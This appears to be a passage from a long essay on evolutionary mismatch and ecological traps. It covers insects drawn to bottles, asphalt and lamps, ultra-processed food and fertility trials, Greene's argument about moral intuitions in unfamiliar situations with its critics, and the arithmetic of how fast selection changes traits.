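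Female beetles are large, brown and covered in small dimples that reflect light much as the bumps near the base of a stubby beer bottle did. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), Gwynne explains that males evolved to prefer the largest brown female because larger females carry more eggs. This preference needs no upper limit as long as nothing larger than a female looks like one. Biologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial object that triggers a stronger response than the natural one does.

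The evidence for the preference is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The experiment compared bottles only with other bottles, and Gwynne said only that females were "probably losing mates". Ants certainly killed some males, since Rentz recalled finding pieces of many beetles around the more attractive bottles. But Scientific American noted that nobody had studied the effect on the population. *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that experts saw no threat to the species because so much of the bush has no bottles.

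KUNC also says that brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles. Gwynne wrote to the brewery but got no answer, and neither he nor Rentz could confirm the reason. The males kept their preference. Mitchell describes park rangers who saw dozens of them trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies provide a more thorough test. Adults live only briefly, and females lay their eggs on water. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species swarming, mating and laying eggs on a dry road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. An egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all those laid on asphalt die.

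The researchers suspected that the cue was polarised light. The waves in ordinary daylight vibrate in many directions, but light reflected from a smooth, level surface vibrates mostly horizontally. Many water insects can see the difference, and for their ancestors a large patch of horizontally polarised light nearly always meant water.

In May and June of 1996 and 1997, Kriska and colleagues laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on the road and changed their positions at random. They then counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each sheet in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil.

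| Surface | Polarisation of reflected light | Brightness compared with foil | Attraction for mayflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 23% | Very strong |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | 26% | Strong |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | 18% | Slight |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | 24% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | 98% | Almost none |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | 100% | Almost none |

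The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, so darkness can't explain why the mayflies chose the plastic. Smell can't explain it either, because the white plastic was the same material, and neither can temperature, because the sheets were equally warm. When the researchers moved the black plastic slowly through the air, the swarm followed, but only while they held it level. When they netted mayflies and put them on another surface, the insects flew back to the plastic.

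Asphalt may attract mayflies more than the creek does. Ripples on the creek scatter the reflected light, and light returning from below the surface weakens the horizontal polarisation. The creek also runs mostly under trees, while mayflies need open sky to mate. Kriska and colleagues did not count landings on the creek and the road side by side, so they did not measure how strongly mayflies prefer one to the other. But the insects at least do not avoid the road, and their eggs die there, which is enough for an equal-preference trap.

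### Why insects circle lamps

Moths around a lamp look like another case of a preference gone wrong. One popular explanation was that insects navigate by the moon and mistake lamps for it. Another was that they fly towards light to escape, as they might head for a gap in the leaves. In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas by filming insects in three dimensions, both in the field (477 recordings) and in a laboratory, where the insects had tiny markers on their backs.

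The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, and rarely flew straight at it. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest part of their view, and many of them stay upright by keeping their backs to the brightest part. Beside a lamp, this reflex tips an insect sideways and steers it into a circle. An insect that flies over the lamp turns upside down and falls.

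Fabian and colleagues then switched between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect steering by the lamp as if it were the moon should keep it on the same side of its body, but insects reversed direction in 25 of the 37 trials where they moved to the second lamp. When the researchers lit a white sheet overhead to imitate the sky, insects flew normally beneath it. A computer model with only the tilting reflex reproduced the circling, stalls and dives.

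Lamps trap insects near them without the insects wanting to be there. A gust of wind was enough to scatter the circling insects, whereas the jewel beetles held on until someone pulled them off. Both kinds of insect respond to an outdated cue, but only the beetles act on an outdated value. The remedy differs too, since shielding a lamp so that it doesn't shine upwards helps an insect that can't tell which way is up.

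The reflex may not fully explain how insects behave around lamps. Vinegar flies and the three oleander hawkmoths in the laboratory flew over lamps without trouble. Fabian and colleagues did not test how insects respond from far away, though they cite an experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it.

### Ultra-processed food

Researchers almost always reserve the word "trap" for animals and use "mismatch" for people. *Evolution of the polycrisis* suggests that this habit may have kept them from looking closely at the cues that mislead people. Feeding trials are an exception, and many of them study ultra-processed foods, industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals that are made largely from refined ingredients and additives.

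*Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial, in which 20 adults lived in a hospital research ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people ate as much as they liked. They ate about 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

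According to *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?*, the participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant. This counts against a simple version of the explanation that people inherited a taste for rich food and factories now make food tastier than anything their ancestors had.

Hall later ran a trial of four diets, which he described in an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group. People overate on ultra-processed diets with many calories per gram, perhaps more so when the food was also "hyperpalatable", which roughly means rich in combinations such as fat and sugar. They did not overeat on an ultra-processed diet that was low in both respects, even though it contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. So processing itself seems to matter less than calories per gram. Eating speed may matter too. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*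 compared two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed, one quick to eat and one slow, and found a lasting effect on how much people ate.

People may judge when to stop eating partly by the bulk of the food and the time they spend chewing. Those cues would have worked well when most food was bulky. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of Hall's first trial, fits this idea. On the unprocessed diet, people's meals weighed 57 per cent more but contained fewer calories, about 719 compared with 830. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* used data from the same trial to argue that people are also sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, and so do not simply eat until they reach a fixed weight of food.

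Other trials have had mixed results:

- Nine Japanese men ate about 814 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) warns that this trial was very small, that participants knew which diet they were on, and that the diets differed in fibre.
- In a three-week trial with 43 young men living at home, intake did not differ significantly between the diets, according to *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026). The men lost weight on the less processed diet and did not gain on the other.
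- *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) gave 55 adults in England two eight-week diets that both met national guidelines. They lost about 2.1 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.1 per cent on ultra-processed food.

The trials show that appetite limits how much people eat less well with some modern foods than with others. They don't show an evolutionary trap, because people got one diet at a time and the trials did not measure which they preferred. Gaining a kilogram in two weeks is also weak evidence of how many children someone will have. The argument that this appetite is outdated rests mainly on weight and health, which bear more directly on welfare than on evolutionary fitness.

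### Falling fertility

Birth rates bear directly on fitness. The United Nations estimates that the world's fertility rate fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.25 in 2024. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself without migration. South Korea's official rate was 0.72 in 2023 and 0.75 in 2024. If it stayed at 0.75, a hundred people, half of them women, would have about 38 children and 14 grandchildren.

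Part of the worldwide fall in birth rates offsets lower child mortality. For most of history nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so five births produced fewer than three adults, while two births today produce almost two. But a rate of 0.75 births per woman is too low to replace the population even if every child survives.

People still want most of what their ancestors wanted, including sex, companionship, comfort and respect, and parents love the children they have. But contraception now allows sex without births, and earning respect often takes years of study and work at an age when earlier generations were raising families. Natural selection favored these desires because they used to lead to children. It didn't give people an overriding desire for many descendants, so nothing in these pursuits offsets the drop in births.

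A rival explanation is that small families still serve fitness. Parents with fewer children can give each of them more, so the children might do better and eventually leave more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this with about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and the generations that followed. Descendants of small families had more social and economic success, but they were not more numerous. This is good evidence against the rival explanation, though it comes from one country.

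Even so, mismatch explains only part of the decline. France has had modern contraception for decades, and its fertility rate in 2024 was about 1.6, more than twice South Korea's. Inherited values can help explain why people can want a full life and still have few children, but the difference between the two countries must come mostly from something else, such as housing, working hours or what people expect of mothers.

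### How to tell a tested mismatch from a story

Many critics object that anyone can invent a mismatch story by picking a modern habit and imagining an ancestor it would have helped. The theory that moths circle lamps because they mistake them for the moon shows that this danger is real. It had a plausible ancient cue and a plausible modern mistake, but it failed once someone filmed the insects closely.

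The biologist Robertson raised the same worry about ecological traps in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, warning that much of the work cited in support of them "may be weak at best". Robertson and Blumstein later found 594 papers on traps, of which 43 clearly met both parts of the test and concerned species with a known conservation status. The other 551 did not necessarily all fail the test, since many may have been reviews or covered species that nobody had assessed. Still, there are far fewer good demonstrations than papers.

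To make a convincing claim, researchers need to name a particular cue and outcome and give some reason to think that the two went together in ancestral conditions. They then need to change only the cue, see whether behaviour changes with it, and measure how much the resulting choice reduces survival or the number of offspring. The cases above meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Case | Evidence about the cue | Evidence of preference | Evidence of lost fitness |
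|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel beetles | A few bottles of different kinds | Strong, but only among bottles | Some deaths, no count of lost offspring |
| Mayflies | Controlled experiments | Strong among test surfaces | Eggs on asphalt die |
| Insects at lamps | Controlled experiments | Little at close range | Crashes, no count of deaths |
| Ultra-processed food | Trials that vary calories per gram and eating speed | Not measured | Not measured |
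| Low fertility | No experiment | People choose small families | Fewer descendants in the Swedish families |

A better test compares the value of a choice before and after a change. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, did this with spider mites in a laboratory. The mites chose cucumber plants over tomato plants at the start and still did ten generations later, when the choice had become harmful. Nobody can run such an experiment on people, so claims about human mismatch usually depend on several weaker kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

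Another objection is that there was no single ancestral environment. Human ancestors lived in forests, deserts and the Arctic, and ate very different foods. This is a serious problem for advice to live as "our ancestors" did, since it doesn't specify which ancestors to copy. It is less of a problem for a claim about a single cue. Mayfly ancestors bred in many different places, but polarised light indicated water in nearly all of them. Claims about human food also need to be specific. Some ancestors ate honey, nuts and animal fat, so calorie-dense food is not new, though having it cheaply at every meal may be.

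How much ancestral conditions varied also affects how much mismatch to expect. In Rayo and Robson's model, selection makes an animal rely more on its own information where inherited information was less precise. People whose ancestors lived in many climates should therefore adapt easily to a new one. They have more reason to distrust their preferences about things that stayed the same everywhere until recently.

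Population growth is the strongest evidence against a sweeping theory of mismatch. The world held perhaps a few million people before farming and now holds more than eight billion, nearly all of them living in ways that no forager did. By the standard of fitness, inherited values together with learning did extremely well through about ten thousand years of change. This rules out the idea that a new way of life generally makes inherited values useless. But it can't show that each value helped, because farming, clean water and vaccines could increase the population even while some appetites did harm. Past growth also doesn't mean that present values would sustain it, as South Korea's very low birth rate shows.

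### Inherited values that still work

One way to find out whether an inherited value still works is to see what happens to people who lack it. A few people are born unable to feel pain. They bite their tongues, burn their hands and walk on broken bones, and some die young from injuries they didn't notice. Pain still protects everyone else, as do thirst and the urge to breathe. All three depend on facts about the body that have stayed the same as ways of life have changed.

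The same person's appetite can guide them well on one diet and badly on another. In Hall's first trial, people ate more carbohydrate and fat on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, but about the same amount of protein. They lost weight on the unprocessed diet without being told to eat less. Similarly, a male jewel beetle's preference for large brown females helps him find mates in the bush, but beside the road it can lead him to try to mate with discarded beer bottles.

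## Whether moral intuitions can be trusted in unfamiliar situations

The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that moral intuitions, like appetites, can guide people well in one setting and badly in another. These intuitions are quick judgments of right and wrong made without conscious reasoning, usually accompanied by a feeling. Most people have one when they imagine shoving a stranger off a bridge. Greene thinks such reactions deserve trust in everyday life, but not in situations too different from those that formed them.

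### Greene's argument

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Quick emotional reactions are the automatic settings. They take little effort and usually work well, but nobody can adjust them on the spot. Conscious reasoning is the manual mode, which is slower and easier to get wrong but can deal with almost any situation. The argument then runs as follows:

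1. Quick reactions work well only if they carry information about how acts of that kind tend to turn out.
2. As far as anyone knows, this information can come only from genes, culture or personal experience. All three depend on trial and error. Ancestors who made fatal mistakes left fewer descendants, groups drop customs that fail, and a child who hits a playmate gets hit back.
3. Some moral problems are unfamiliar, meaning that people have inadequate experience of all three kinds to draw on.
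4. Quick reactions to these problems could be reliable only by luck.
5. When people face unfamiliar problems, they should therefore rely less on quick emotional reactions and more on conscious reasoning.

Greene calls this conclusion the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, because "it would be a cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about problems nothing had prepared them for. Under this principle, people should still rely on intuition for most decisions. Someone who calculates whether to keep a promise to a friend has more chances to make a mistake than someone who just keeps it.

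Greene also uses the principle to defend consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately make acts right or wrong. He argues that when people refuse to sacrifice one person to save several, they are mainly reacting quickly, and that when they are willing to do so, they are mainly reasoning. If he is right, consequentialism should do better on unfamiliar problems. A reader can accept the five steps without accepting this further claim.

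Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, describes two ways learned reactions can go wrong. A rat that has learned to turn right out of a red room to find cheese will keep turning right after someone moves the cheese. Greene calls this bad data, because the cases the rat learned from no longer represent the case it faces. Another rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste. Its surroundings haven't changed, but every meal feels like a success, so practice strengthens the habit. Greene calls this bad training. Inherited values can fail in both ways, since a change in the way of life can alter an act's results and make the pleasure it brings misleading.

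### Which problems count as unfamiliar

A problem can be new without being unfamiliar in Greene's sense. Chess experts see good moves in positions that have never occurred before, because they have played thousands of similar ones. An old problem can be unfamiliar if people never find out how their decisions turned out. Deciding whether to help distant people by donating online is plausibly an unfamiliar problem. No forager could save a stranger on another continent, so natural selection could not have corrected people's feelings about doing so.

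Other cases are harder to classify. Dale (2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity in *Neurons and normativity*. *Cognitive Miracles*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. To know that a problem is unfamiliar, people must know which experience their quick reactions need and whether they have had it. Unless they already understand how those reactions work, they don't know this and can't tell when to apply the principle.

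Greene proposes disagreement as a practical sign that a situation is unfamiliar. If two people agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one of them has a misleading intuition. Unless they can tell which, both should trust their intuitions less. This is sensible advice, but disagreement is a poor test of unfamiliarity, since people have argued for thousands of years about problems as familiar as how harshly to punish thieves. Agreement doesn't show that intuitions suit a situation either, because people who all inherited the same outdated reaction would not disagree.

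It may work better to find out which feature of a situation a reaction responds to, and then ask whether that feature still matters in the new situation. Greene and others have done the first step in great detail for one reaction.

### The footbridge experiments

The experiments use a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one version, a bystander can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person, and most people approve. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people disapprove of pushing him, even though either action would kill one person and save five.

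In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) investigated what makes the footbridge case seem worse. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, and each person read one of four versions in which a man named Joe makes the workman fall.

| What Joe does | Readers | Uses his own force | Touches the man | Stands near him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with his hands | 154 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
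| Pushes with a pole | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the man | 160 | No | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | 82 | No | No | No |

Readers rated how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference. But readers rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Greene and colleagues call the relevant feature personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that acts on the victim.

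In a second experiment, 91 people considered a story in which the only way to save five drowning swimmers is to get a passenger off a speedboat, and the passenger can't swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 permissible, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing him with hands, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbled off the back.

Personal force mattered only when the agent harmed the victim as a means to the goal, not as a side effect. The researchers showed this partly by reanalysing seven-point ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study.

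| Average rating | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

The researchers asked readers what they thought would really happen, since people might dislike the push simply because they doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. Readers who expected a worse result did rate the acts as less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

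Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped as Eastern, Southern and Western. Personal force lowered the ratings in all three groups, by 0.85, 1.10 and 0.59 points respectively on a nine-point scale in the trolley stories. The combined effect of force and intention was clear in the Western countries, but the evidence for it elsewhere was mostly inconclusive. The main analysis excluded 81 per cent of the participants, many of them because they already knew such dilemmas, but the effect of personal force was just as clear with everyone included. Most participants were young, educated and online, and none came from small hunter-gatherer societies, whose way of life would be the most informative comparison.

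Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found a similar mixture in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. People everywhere ranked the dilemmas in the same order, but their willingness to sacrifice one person varied a lot between countries. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, this willingness was significantly lower in Eastern countries than Western ones.

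A reaction found in so many countries could be inherited, but every child could also learn it, since pushing people hurts them everywhere. Greene once suggested that the reaction was largely innate and now thinks it is mainly learned. He doesn't think this makes it a reliable guide to the footbridge case. Whether ancestors or individuals did the learning, they learned in a world where violence nearly always made things worse, while the footbridge story is set up so that violence makes things better.

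However, the experiments don't show which of the two reactions is mistaken. People may be too squeamish about pushing someone off the footbridge or too calm about using the switch. If muscle force has no moral importance, killing someone with a switch could be just as bad as killing them by hand. Being too calm is the more worrying error in modern life, where people can do great harm without using physical force.

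### Berker on what the neuroscience adds

Greene's earlier work used brain scans to show that dilemmas like the footbridge provoke more emotion. In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker argued that this neuroscience adds nothing to the case against the intuitions. In the version of that case he thought most promising, people react to features such as how up-close and personal the harm is, and those features are morally irrelevant. Brain scans cannot show that a feature is morally irrelevant. That premise needs a moral judgment, which is made without experiments and probably rests on intuition itself.

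Berker made a similar objection to the idea that emotional reactions are shortcuts that misfire. He argued that we can't know a shortcut has misfired unless we already know the right answer. He also pointed out that evolution shaped the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, so an evolutionary origin can't discredit only the emotional reactions.

Greene accepts that science alone can't settle what is right or wrong, but he thinks it can reveal facts that people then judge by standards they already hold. Suppose a study finds that judges give longer sentences to defendants with a certain accent. Almost everyone already accepts the moral premise that accents shouldn't affect sentences, but the study still matters because the judges didn't know that accents were affecting them. Similarly, few people who condemn the push would give "he used his muscles" as their reason.

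Berker is right about the brain scans, since the ratings alone show what people respond to. But his objection has less force against the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, which Greene published five years later. The principle assumes only that reactions need relevant experience to be reliable and that some problems lie outside that experience, so nobody has to decide beforehand which features are morally irrelevant. The claim about experience comes from the study of learning and doesn't depend on brain scans.

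### Railton on intuitions that learn

In 2014 the philosopher Peter Railton replied to the view that intuition is fast and rigid. He argued that intuitions come from learning systems, shared with other mammals, that combine a great deal of experience and adjust as circumstances change. In his main example, a defence lawyer has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, though she can't say why. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling was neither inherited nor automatic, and it led her to do something new.

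Railton applies the same idea to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. People condemn them but struggle to explain why. Railton says the condemnation may still be wise, because the pair risked their relationship and were lucky that it survived, and people's intuitions can reflect more information than they can put into words.

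Railton also questions whether personal force explains as much as it seems to. In one of his stories, a person saves a busload of people by pushing an innocent man into a terrorist who is about to board with a bomb. Most of the people he informally asked approved, although the act involves a deliberate, deadly push. Greene replies that the push may still feel bad and that the context may help people override the feeling. He accepts that moral reactions may depend on features that nobody has studied yet.

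Greene says that he and Railton differ mostly in emphasis, and he quotes Railton's own warning that intuitions can only be as good as the experience behind them. He adds that years of varied experience can shape a reaction that is still impossible to change at the moment of decision. For example, someone may decide to push the man and still feel horrified.

Railton is most convincing about cases like the lawyer's. She had spent years in courtrooms, where she could see at once from the jurors' faces how she was doing. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the environment is predictable and people have had the chance to learn its patterns. A driver whose exhaust adds slightly to a flood thirty years later gets no feedback about that harm, so her moral feelings can't adjust to it, however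 well they adjust to feedback in general.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Greene imagines a prosecutor who reads the jury even better than the lawyer does and uses the jurors' prejudices to convict an innocent man. The prosecutor has excellent intuitions about what persuades people, which is different from what is right. Similarly, people can learn which opinions on abortion or climate change their friends reward. Greene thinks intuitions therefore work fairly well for conflicts between an individual and the group, and much worse for conflicts between groups.

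But people have sometimes overcome such biases through experience. Railton suggests that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage because they discovered that relatives, friends and colleagues were gay. Greene agrees, but thinks the case is unusual. Gay children are born into hostile families as well as friendly ones, so many opponents of same-sex marriage loved someone who was gay, whereas white parents with strong racial prejudices don't unexpectedly have a black child.

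### Willingness to pay for birds

Moral feelings may also fail to grow with the number of victims. In a much-discussed 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and asked how much their household would pay for nets to keep the birds out. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

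The first group's answer works out at 4 cents a bird and the last group's at less than a twentieth of a cent. The last group would pay only 10 per cent more for a hundred times as many birds, which is very little even allowing for limited budgets. One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel.

The study has weaknesses. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population, which made them sound similar. The payments were imaginary. Exxon, which had an interest in discrediting such surveys because of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research. The economist Richard Carson reviewed the literature in 1997 and found that most tests detected some effect of scale.

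Later experiments suggest when people are likely to ignore numbers. In 2004 Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked students how much they would give to save either one panda or four. Students offered more for four than for one when dots stood for the pandas, but about the same for both when they saw appealing photographs. People also respond to proportions. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people preferred saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

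Together these experiments support only the claim that feeling alone is a poor guide to how much more a larger number matters. The earlier account of selection would predict this. Our ancestors never had to choose between saving 2,000 and 200,000 of anything, so selection could not have adjusted our feelings to the difference.

### Persson and Savulescu on distant and collective harms

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral feelings suited the way people lived for most of history, when they had small groups and simple tools and could affect only those nearby in the near future. People care most about relatives and friends, feel little for strangers, discount the distant future, and feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. They also feel less responsible when many others contribute to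 the same harm.

Modern technology has changed what people can do to one another without changing their moral feelings. Suppose ten million drivers together cause a thousand deaths a year through air pollution. Each driver's share is one ten-thousandth of a death, and none of them meets a victim. A villager who killed a neighbour would feel terrible guilt, but the drivers feel almost none, even though together they kill a thousand people.

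Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity may be unable to deal with climate change or weapons of mass destruction unless people become morally better. They doubt that education will be enough, and they want scientists to look for drugs or other biomedical means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

The experiments on scale support part of this diagnosis, but the history of the ozone layer is evidence against the pessimistic conclusion. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer, and it is now recovering. Many of the people the treaty protected were not yet born, and the damage came from millions of refrigerators and spray cans. Consumers didn't need to feel guilty about using these products, because the law changed what manufacturers could put in them. This shows that institutions can sometimes solve problems that individual moral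 feelings can't. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than those chemicals were, however, so the same success isn't guaranteed with them.

### Buchanan and Powell on cues of threat

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a different reply to Persson and Savulescu's claim that people feel little for strangers. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that hostility to outsiders is a flexible response to signs of danger. Some water fleas grow spines or helmets when they detect chemicals from predators, and save the energy when they don't. Similarly, people may become suspicious of outsiders when they notice signs of infectious disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, and extend their moral concern more widely when they feel safe.

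The evolutionary reasoning is plausible. Strangers could bring disease or attack, but also trade, allies and mates. An ancestor who was always hostile would have missed the benefits, and one who was always trusting might have been killed. Since the danger surely varied, selection could favour a response that varied with it.

Buchanan and Powell also point to the abolition of slavery, the spread of women's rights and laws against cruelty to animals. Human genes can't have changed enough in two or three centuries to explain these changes, so people must have had the capacity for wider concern all along. This is strong evidence against the view that human nature confines moral concern to a small group, but weaker evidence that safety widened that concern. The British campaign against the slave trade grew in the 1780s, when infectious disease still killed a large share of children, and wealth,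 literacy and religious movements also changed over the same period.

If they are right about the mechanism, wider concern is fragile, because people would become hostile again whenever the signs of danger returned. Those signs may also be misleading. A politician who describes immigrants as criminals and carriers of disease can provoke the same hostility in a country that has rarely been safer. In that case the value still adjusts well, but it relies on an outdated cue.

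Their reply also fails to address the problem of scale. A person may care sincerely about strangers on every continent and still offer the same amount to save 2,000 of them as to save 200,000. Our ancestors dealt with both dangerous and friendly strangers, but never with so many victims.

### Whether reasoning escapes the problem

Greene's advice helps only if deliberate reasoning does better than intuition on unfamiliar problems. Reasoning about what to do has to start from some claim about what is good, which critics say is just another intuition. Greene agrees that every moral judgment rests on some basic evaluation, such as that happiness is good. But he thinks a quick reaction attaches value directly to an act, such as pushing, while reasoning attaches it to a goal, such as fewer deaths, and then works out which act will achieve that goal. If the usual connection between acts and results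 changes, the goal still gives guidance, just as a rat with a map can find cheese that someone has moved.

This protects reasoning from bad data but not from bad training. As Greene acknowledges, even a rat with a perfect map will eat poisoned food if it doesn't know about the poison. Likewise, reasoning well would help people with harmful inherited goals pursue them more efficiently. The goal of happiness also has an evolutionary history, since our ancestors took pleasure in what helped them reproduce. Whether that history counts against the goal depends partly on whether moral truths exist independently of us, which a later section discusses. Sackris and Dale go further and argue that people have no clear grounds for preferring either system as a source of moral knowledge.

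Careful thought does not reliably remove the influence of quick reactions. Greene warns that long deliberation over good and bad intuitions may only produce a compromise between them. Reasoning can also serve group loyalty. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that Americans with opposing cultural values disagreed about the risks of climate change, and that the disagreement was greatest among those with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers.

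Still, people can draw their premises from situations in which intuition is trustworthy. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer then argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people should make similar sacrifices for children dying far away. He thus extended a judgment about a long-familiar kind of situation to one in which feeling is weak.

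The step from saving the child in the pond to helping the distant child still depends on judging that distance doesn't matter, and consistency alone doesn't justify that judgment. A heartless reader could be consistent by saving neither child. Most people find this far harder to accept than giving some money away, so the argument also relies on an intuition about the familiar case to conclude that we should help both children rather than neither.

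Greene uses a similar method to test a common objection to utilitarianism, that slavery could in principle maximise happiness. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life in return for owning one for the other half. Most people lack useful intuitions about a society's total happiness, but they know what it is like to be hurt, to take orders and to miss their family, and that is enough for them to refuse.

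## How fast natural selection can supply new values

People would have less need to work out new values themselves if natural selection could replace the old ones in time. The spider mites that kept choosing a harmful plant for ten generations suggest that it can't, but ten generations is a short time in evolution. The speed of selection depends mainly on how large an advantage the new value brings and whether some individuals already have it.

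### The arithmetic for one gene

Suppose a variant of one gene gives its carriers a liking for a new and nourishing food, and that they leave 5 per cent more surviving offspring than everyone else. In the simplest model, each individual has one copy of the gene. If *p* is the share of the population with the variant and *s* is its advantage, here 0.05, the share in the next generation is

*p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sp*).

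The odds of carrying the variant, *p*/(1 − *p*), therefore grow by a factor of 1 + *s* every generation. In logarithms, after *t* generations,

ln[*p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)] = ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *t* ln(1 + *s*).

When a variant spreads from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. If that ratio grows by 5 per cent each generation, the spread takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05 = 9.19 / 0.0488, or about 188 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 4,700 years.

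| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 23,100 |
| 5% | 188 | 4,700 |
| 20% | 50 | 1,260 |
| 100% | 13 | 330 |

A favoured variant spreads especially slowly at first. With a 5 per cent advantage, its frequency rises only from 1 to 1.2 per cent in a century, or four generations.

Very strong selection is much faster. Where most people have one child or none, a genetic variant that made people want a big family might double the number of children its carriers have. It would then spread to most of the population in about 330 years, which is still several lifetimes. No known variant has this effect.

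The model also makes selection look faster than it often is, because it starts with a variant that already has a frequency of 1 per cent. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and even with a 5 per cent advantage it dies out by chance about nine times in ten. People also carry two copies of most genes, and if a variant works only in those who have two copies of it, selection hardly affects it while it is rare. At a frequency of 1 per cent, only one person in 10,000 has two copies.

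A taste or a fear probably depends on many genes with small effects, and it may then change sooner or later than the model predicts. It may change sooner because a population already contains many combinations of the variants, so selection doesn't have to wait for a mutation. Breeders predict the change in a trait's average over one generation as

*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is how far the average of those who become parents differs from the average of their whole generation, and *h*² is the share of that difference their offspring inherit. If parents are 0.1 standard deviations bolder than their generation and *h*² is 0.4, boldness rises by 0.04 standard deviations a generation. It rises by a full standard deviation in 25 generations, or 625 years.

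Values may take longer to change because the genetic variants that affect them often affect other traits too. Variants that make people bolder might also weaken their resistance to some disease, which would slow the variants' spread. If selection favors boldness in one century and caution in the next, the changes cancel out.

### Fast evolution in humans

Humans have evolved quickly since some of them took up farming. Most mammals digest milk sugar poorly after weaning, and so did nearly all people until several thousand years ago. Dairy farming then favoured gene variants that keep the digestive enzyme lactase working in adults. *Constructing stability* gives this as an example of culture changing selection on genes. Most people in northern Europe now carry a variant that was rare there 5,000 years ago. This variant gave them a new ability, not a new value. Infants already like milk, and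 the variant let adults keep drinking it without stomach trouble.

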